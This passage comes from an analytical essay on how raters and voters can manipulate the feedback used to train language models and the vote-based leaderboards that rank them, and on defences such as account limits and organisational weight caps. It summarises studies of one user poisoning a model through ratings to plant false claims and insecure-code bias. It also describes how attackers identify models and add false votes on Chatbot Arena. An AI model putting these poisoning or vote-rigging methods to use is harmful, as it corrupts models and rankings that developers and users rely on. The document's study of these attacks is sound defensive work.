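Their example is a matching market in which people may misreport their preferences but not their sex or other traits. The condition is the usual strategyproofness in the large, except that it covers only lies that keep a person within their own group. The proof for envy-free rules still works almost unchanged, because it compares only two reports at a time and both now come from the same group.

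The extension assumes that every group grows. Each participant's group is part of a random draw from a single distribution that gives every group a positive share, so doubling the pool roughly doubles each group. Azevedo and Budish mention that one could instead specify how each group's size grows, but they do not work this out.

Suppose only specialists decide how the model answers medical prompts, by the sum rule, and they make up 1% of the pool. As the pool grows from 500 to 10,000, the number of specialists rises from 5 to 100, and the average gain for a specialist at 0.5 falls from 0.075 to 0.020. If the developer instead keeps the same five specialists and hires only generalists, the gain stays at 0.075 however large the pool becomes, because only the specialists' reports count on these prompts. Azevedo and Budish do not discuss a group of fixed size, but this result follows from the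 calculation.

A rater who always supplies 20% of the labels is a group of one, and a larger pool can increase that rater's gain from exaggerating. Suppose the others' mean is again −0.2 and the pool grows from 100 to 10,000 raters. The standard deviation of the others' total falls from 0.04 to 0.004, so their total is almost certain to lie between −0.2 and −0.1, the range in which a rater at 0.5 gains by exaggerating. The average gain rises from 0.39 to almost 0.5. Adding raters makes the others' total more predictable, so the exaggeration works more reliably, much as it did with the bonus for agreeing with the majority.

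### What one user's feedback can do

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested how far one user's ratings can shift a trained model. They simulated a user who could only write prompts and rate the responses, and trained a small open model on that user's ratings mixed with ordinary feedback.

In one experiment, the user supplied 200 of 2,000 training examples and favoured false claims about animals that do not exist. In multiple-choice tests, the original model chose the false claim 5% of the time, while the trained model chose it 51% or 65% of the time, depending on the form of the user's prompts. The model's score on a general knowledge test stayed about the same, so a developer who checked only that score would probably have missed the change.

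Adding other people's feedback did little to weaken the effect. In a test with false financial news, the model chose the false claim 34% of the time before the user's feedback. The increase became statistically significant with 100 examples from the user, and the rate was still 73% when the developer's data contained 100 ordinary examples for each of the user's. Hillel and colleagues conclude that the effect depends mainly on the absolute number of the user's examples. They suggest that ordinary feedback on other subjects pushes the model in unrelated directions. The Bradley-Terry calculation is consistent with this, since labels that carry no information about a claim cannot offset a label that does.

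The effect was much weaker when the model wrote free-text answers. With up to 5,000 training examples, up to 40% of them from the user, the model did not repeat the invented facts or false news. Even when the user supplied 5,000 of 10,000 examples, the false content appeared in only 16% of answers. A bias towards insecure code was easier to create and appeared in 60% of free-text answers after 200 examples. Hillel and colleagues suggest that feedback shifts a model more easily towards something it already does sometimes than towards a new fact that contradicts its earlier training.

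They also tried direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on pairs of responses without a separate reward model. With this method, they report the false claims in 11% of multiple-choice answers and 5% of free answers. These figures are far lower than the main results, though the researchers call the effects comparable.

These experiments used models with about seven billion parameters and could not test the safeguards that commercial developers may apply. They also trained the policy directly on the ratings, so they did not measure one rater's influence on a pooled reward model.

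The simulated user's 200 examples were not an extreme amount of feedback, however, since MultiPref's raters averaged 184 labels each. The main difference is that developers usually assign paid raters pairs on many subjects, while this user could aim all 200 ratings at one. A platform that learns from its users' own prompts therefore lets a determined person concentrate their feedback on one subject, which a paid rater with the same number of labels usually cannot do.

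Strategyproofness would not remove this opportunity, because it only stops raters from gaining by misreporting their preferences. A user who really wants the model to make the false claim is reporting honestly when they upvote it.

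## Raters who act together

The simulated user in those experiments acted alone, but people who want the same answer from a model can also act together. Epsilon-incentive-compatibility, asymptotic strategyproofness and strategyproofness in the large all bound what one rater gains by lying while everyone else's behaviour stays the same. None of these guarantees limits what even two raters can gain by changing their reports together.

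Two raters acting together may be able to manipulate a rule that no single rater can. Suppose a rule draws one rater at random from a pool of k and gives that rater's favourite response. One rater values responses x, y and z at 1, 0.9 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.9 and 1. If both are honest, each expects 1/k from the cases where one of them is drawn. If both name y, each expects 1.8/k. Neither would gain by naming y if the other stayed honest. If 5% of the pool held each view and all of them agreed to name y, each would gain 0.04 in expectation, whatever the pool size.

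Strategyproofness in the large also assumes that the other raters report independently. That assumption fails when an employer tells raters what to prefer, a campaign coordinates their reports, or one person uses many accounts. Suppose two agencies employ 5,000 raters each and give them opposite instructions, so that their reports cancel exactly. If five other raters take part, the result depends only on those five. One of them with a true preference of 0.5 gains about 0.075 on average by exaggerating, the same as in a pool of five raters.

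Reports can also change together without any coordination. If a scandal about a company breaks while the developer is collecting ratings, thousands of raters may honestly turn against answers that praise it. This weakens one rater's reason to lie if it turns an even split into a clear majority, since exaggerating then has almost no influence. If opinion was lopsided and the scandal brings it close to even, a near-tie becomes likely and the reason to lie grows stronger.

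### How large a group must be

Walsh (2009), in *Where are the really hard manipulation problems?*, summarises two of the main theorems on how large a group must be to change the result of a vote. One, published by Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein in 2007, covers scoring rules, which give a candidate a fixed number of points for each place on a ballot, as plurality and the Borda count do. For most of these rules and many distributions of votes, the chance that a group can change the result goes to zero if the group grows more slowly than the square root of the number of voters, and to one if it grows faster.

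In 2008, Lirong Xia and Vincent Conitzer extended the finding to rules such as the single transferable vote. They assumed that everyone outside the group draws their ranking independently from one distribution that gives every ranking a positive probability. For groups larger than √k, they also assumed that all rankings are equally likely, and showed that a simple procedure then almost always finds a set of false ballots that works.

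Neither theorem describes groups of about √k raters, so Walsh simulated them. In his elections, each voter rejects one of three candidates, and the candidate with the least weight of rejections wins. A group of g voters joins k others who reject candidates at random. The chance that the group's favourite wins was close to

1 − (2/3) × exp(−g/√k).

With 10,000 other voters, the formula gives the favourite a 33% chance with no help, 40% with a group of 10, 75% with 100 and 97% with 300. The chance rises smoothly, so even a small group has some effect.

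Xia (2023), in *The Impact of a Coalition*, proves that this pattern holds for many common rules with three or more candidates. The chance that some group of up to g voters could all gain by misreporting is of order g/√k, until it levels off. The votes must be independent but need not all come from the same distribution. The theorem leaves the constants open, so it does not give the chance for a particular pool.

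For scoring rules other than the one in Walsh's simulation, the chance that g voters among k can profitably make the lowest-scoring candidate win is of order (g/√k) raised to the power M − 1, where M is the number of candidates. Ignoring constants, ten voters among 10,000 would have about a one in a thousand chance of doing this with four candidates, compared with a one in ten chance of changing the winner at all.

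The result depends heavily on the independence assumption. Xia also considers an adversary who can alter a fixed share of the votes before the group acts. However small that share is, the group's chance of success no longer shrinks as the pool grows.

### Why √k, and when it fails

The threshold of √k comes from the size of winning margins. Pritchard and Wilson, in *Asymptotics of the minimum manipulating coalition size for positional voting rules*, assume that every voter is equally likely to hold any ranking. Each candidate's score then grows as k, but the differences between scores grow only as √k, so the smallest group that can overturn the result also grows as √k. They also assume that nobody outside the group responds to the manipulation.

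An organiser gains only by recruiting voters who rank the two leading candidates next to each other, because they have the most room to exaggerate. Under the Borda count with three candidates, a voter who ranks the runner-up directly above the winner can raise the runner-up's lead on that ballot from one point to two, as in Carroll's construction. A voter who already has the runner-up first and the winner last cannot add anything. By a normal approximation, the winner leads by about 85 points on average when there are 10,000 voters, so about 85 recruits would be enough to close the gap.

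A clear preference in the pool changes the threshold. Xia (2012), in *How Many Vote Operations Are Needed to Manipulate a Voting System?*, proves that in a large election with k voters, the smallest number of votes someone must change, add or delete to reach a goal is almost always zero, of order √k, of order k, or infinite, meaning no number is enough. The theorem covers nearly all common voting rules and any distribution from which voters independently draw their ballots. Because it includes added votes, it applies to duplicate accounts as well as pacts. It does not establish which of the four cases a given election falls into, or how large k must be before the cases separate.

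Xia gives an artificial rule that falls outside the theorem, and it suggests a possible defence. The rule keeps response a unless b leads by at least k^γ votes, for some γ between 1/2 and 1. With 10,000 raters and γ = 0.75, b needs a lead of 1,000. Under an ordinary majority vote in an evenly split pool, 100 fake accounts would raise b's chance of winning from 50% to about 84%. Under Xia's rule, raising it to 84% would take nearly 1,200 fake accounts. But the rule would also keep a when almost 55% of raters honestly preferred b.

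### The running example with 10,000 raters

The sum rule shows both the √k case and the fixed-share case. In the same invented example, individual reports have a standard deviation of 0.5, so the total of 10,000 reports has a standard deviation of 50.

If 100 raters prefer response a by 0.5 but all report 1, and opinion is otherwise evenly split, their exaggeration raises the total by 50, or one standard deviation. This increases their chance of getting a from about 84% to about 98%. Each member gains 0.068 on average, about 34 times what a lone exaggerator gains in the same pool. If a full-strength preference is worth $100, that is $6.80 each instead of 20 cents, so the argument that raters will ignore tiny gains is weaker for groups.

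Raters join such a group out of loyalty or because they are instructed to, because once 99 members have exaggerated, the hundredth adds only about 0.0003 to their own expected utility by doing the same. But exaggerating never hurts someone who prefers a, so no member has a reason to leave.

A larger group does not always gain more by lying. The gain peaks at about 0.081 per member for a group of roughly 70, and a group of 1,000 would win by reporting honestly. The lie also does little harm to other raters. It changes the result only if the honest total is within 50 of zero, so the average loss across the pool is less than 0.005 per rater.

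If the other raters lean towards b by 0.1 on average, the same 100 raters contribute 100 to a total that would otherwise be about −990, and have practically no chance of succeeding. A group that makes up a share s of the pool succeeds by exaggerating when s exceeds 0.1 × (1 − s), which happens when s is above about 9%. With honest reports of 0.5, it succeeds when 0.5 × s exceeds 0.1 × (1 − s), which happens when s is above about 17%. A group between those two sizes succeeds only by exaggerating. Because individual reports vary, the chance of success near the lower threshold rises gradually, from about 2% with 820 members to 98% with 1,000.

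| Raters (k) | Group that shifts an evenly split total by one standard deviation | Group that wins by exaggerating against a lean of 0.1 | Group that wins honestly against the same lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 17 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 910 | 1,667 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 90,910 | 166,667 |

*All group members truly prefer a by 0.5.*

In a pool of 100, a lean of 0.1 offers hardly more protection than an even split, because random variation in the reports is about as large as the lean. In a pool of a million, the same lean makes the group needed ninety times as large as it would be with an even split. Adding raters therefore increases the number of people an organiser must recruit with or without a lean, but it reduces the required share of the pool only when opinion is evenly split.

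Lying also does more damage when the pool has a clear preference. If 10% of the raters exaggerate against the lean of 0.1, the model switches to *a* even though the honest average report is −0.04. This loss of 0.04 per rater is the same at any pool size.

A group of 100 raters may lie together without knowing how the other raters lean. If the others' mean is equally likely to be anywhere from −0.5 to 0.5, the lie changes the result about 0.5% of the time. Each member gains 0.0025 on average, which is 100 times a lone rater's gain.

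Under the gradual policy described earlier, the limit on what each rater can gain by exaggerating also rises in proportion to the size of the group. With 10,000 raters and a beta of 100, one rater acting alone can gain at most 0.000625, while 100 raters acting together can each gain up to 0.0625. This limit holds whatever the other raters report. For a group with a fixed share of the pool, the limit depends only on that share and on beta, so adding raters does not lower it, and increasing beta as the pool grows raises it.

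### Vote manipulation on model-comparison sites

Websites that rank language models by public vote provide the most direct evidence on coordinated misreports, because researchers can replay the published votes and add false ones. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) did this with about 1.7 million votes from Chatbot Arena. The site shows voters two answers without naming the models that wrote them, so an attacker must first identify the models. A simple classifier based on word counts recognised a chosen model more than 95% of the time. The simulated attacker voted for that model whenever it seemed to appear and abstained otherwise.

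Moving the second-placed model to first took 696 votes, and moving the fifth-placed model to first took 3,127, less than 0.2% of the pool. Most one-place moves took fewer than 1,000 votes, although one took 3,125. Because the site pairs models at random, the attacker had to submit 206,000 prompts to cast those 3,127 votes.

The votes needed are a small share of the whole pool partly because most votes concern other models. Moving a model up or down by as many as four places took new votes equal to between 0.7% and 16% of those it already had. The lowest-ranked model tested had only 2,443 votes, and 381 more moved it up four places.

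An attacker can also use comparisons in which the favoured model does not appear. The Bradley-Terry model fits all scores together, so a false vote between two other models can lower a rival. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) exploit this in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*. On Chatbot Arena votes, adding 20,000 votes raised a model about ten places when the attacker used every comparison, and about four when the attacker used only those with the favoured model. These results assume that the attacker always knows which models are answering. Adding 100,000 honest votes at the same time reduced the gain by only a place or two.

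Two follow-ups from 2026 measure how the number of votes needed depends on the attacker's choices and on the pool. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) searched 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes for the most influential changes. Reversing three votes or adding nine was enough to change the top model. On MT-bench, the smaller expert-rated benchmark, it took 46 reversals among 3,355 votes, a far larger share. Like the earlier count of removed votes, these numbers show what is possible with the votes already known.

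Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, used about 100,000 votes on 55 models. Their attacker votes for the favoured model if it appears and otherwise for the weaker of the two models shown. The attacker typically needed under 2% of the votes to raise the favoured model two or three places. They also varied the size of the dataset from a quarter of the original to double, while the attacker always controlled about 10% of the votes. The gain in rank stayed nearly constant, so the number of false votes needed for a given gain grew roughly in proportion to the pool.

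The running example predicts this when raters clearly lean one way. Fleisig and colleagues built the larger datasets by resampling existing votes, which roughly preserves the gaps between models while shrinking the random error. The test therefore provides little evidence about contests between equally good models, in which the required share should fall as the pool grows.

| Study | Votes in the pool | False votes | Effect |
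|---|---|---|---|
| *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* | 1.7 million | 696 added | Second place to first |
| *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* | 1.7 million | 3,127 added | Fifth place to first |
| Min and colleagues | 1.7 million | 20,000 added | About ten places up |
| Oyarhoseini and colleagues | 57,477 | 3 reversed or 9 added | New model in first place |
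| Fleisig and colleagues | About 100,000 | Under 2,000 added | Two or three places up |

All these attacks took place in simulations. When the first of these studies appeared, Chatbot Arena said it knew of no attempt to manipulate the live ranking. The site already had some protection against bots and was adding login requirements.

### Defences against false votes

Most of the proposed defences make false votes more expensive. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* estimates that an attack would cost about $440 without any defences, nearly all of it for training the classifier. If the site required a login and limited each account to 50 prompts, the attacker would need 4,120 accounts to submit the 206,000 prompts. If the site rejected repeated prompts, the attacker would need a new classifier for each prompt, at about $2.20 each, or roughly $450,000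 in total. Rejecting repeated prompts would not stop a company that could recognise its own model's answers by a hidden watermark.

A site can also compare each person's votes with those of ordinary voters and flag anyone whose record would be very unlikely by chance. An attacker can avoid detection by voting in line with the public ranking whenever the favoured model is not in the comparison. The site could publish a slightly inaccurate ranking to catch such attackers, but honest readers would see the inaccurate ranking too.

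Min and colleagues also tried discarding any vote for a model whose opponent had more than a 70% chance of winning, based on past votes. False votes still raised the model they favoured by six or seven places, compared with about ten under a looser filter. Such a filter also removes honest votes for models expected to lose, so it would widen the measured gap between models.

A site could instead report small differences as ties. Oyarhoseini and colleagues required the challenger's score to exceed the other model's by more than the statistical uncertainty in both. Meeting this requirement took about 13 times as many changed votes on average. On Chatbot Arena, swapping the models in 22nd and 23rd place took 12 reversed votes instead of 1, which is still very few.

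None of these checks stops people who vote honestly but choose prompts that suit their favourite model. Fleisig and colleagues moved one model from 33rd to 18th place by adding existing comparisons in Hungarian, a language in which it did well. Paid raters have less opportunity to do this because the developer assigns their comparisons.

### Capping the weight of an organisation

For paid raters, the most obvious group is an employer's staff, and a developer can cap the total weight of any one organisation. In a hypothetical example, one agency supplies 1,500 of 10,000 raters, all of whom prefer a by 0.5, and the other 8,500 prefer b by 0.1. If everyone is honest, the average report is −0.01 and the model picks b. If the agency tells its staff to exaggerate their preference to 1, the average rises to 0.065 and the model picks a. With the agency's weight capped at 5%, the average is −0.045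 and the model picks b even if the staff exaggerate.

With a cap on each agency's weight, the developer should count how many agencies would have to act together to overturn a result. An agency that dictates its raters' reports acts as a single rater. If it has 15% of the weight, the pool's effective number of raters is about 44, and the 5% cap raises this to about 380. Exaggerators need about 9% of the weight to overturn the lean of 0.1, so it would take two agencies acting together under the 5% cap and ten under a 1% cap.

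Close contests need a much tighter cap, well below 1/√k. In an evenly split pool of 10,000, an organisation with 1% of the weight can shift the total by one standard deviation, as the 100 exaggerators above can. If every rater works for one of 100 equal employers and each employer dictates its staff's reports, the pool behaves like 100 raters. An employer who prefers a by 0.5 then gains 0.020 by exaggerating, ten times what an independent rater gains among 10,000.

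Fleisig and colleagues suggest grouping similar prompts and weighting the groups equally, so that a flood of prompts in one language cannot dominate the ranking. But equal weighting could give a small group of voters more influence than before. If 40 languages count equally and one has only 20 of 100,000 votes, each of those 20 votes weighs 125 times the average. A cap on each group's weight avoids this because it reduces the weight of large groups without raising small groups to the same level.

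Caps also depend on knowing which agency each rater works for. An agency that registers its 1,500 raters under 30 different company names has 0.5% of the weight under each, so a 5% cap would not affect it.
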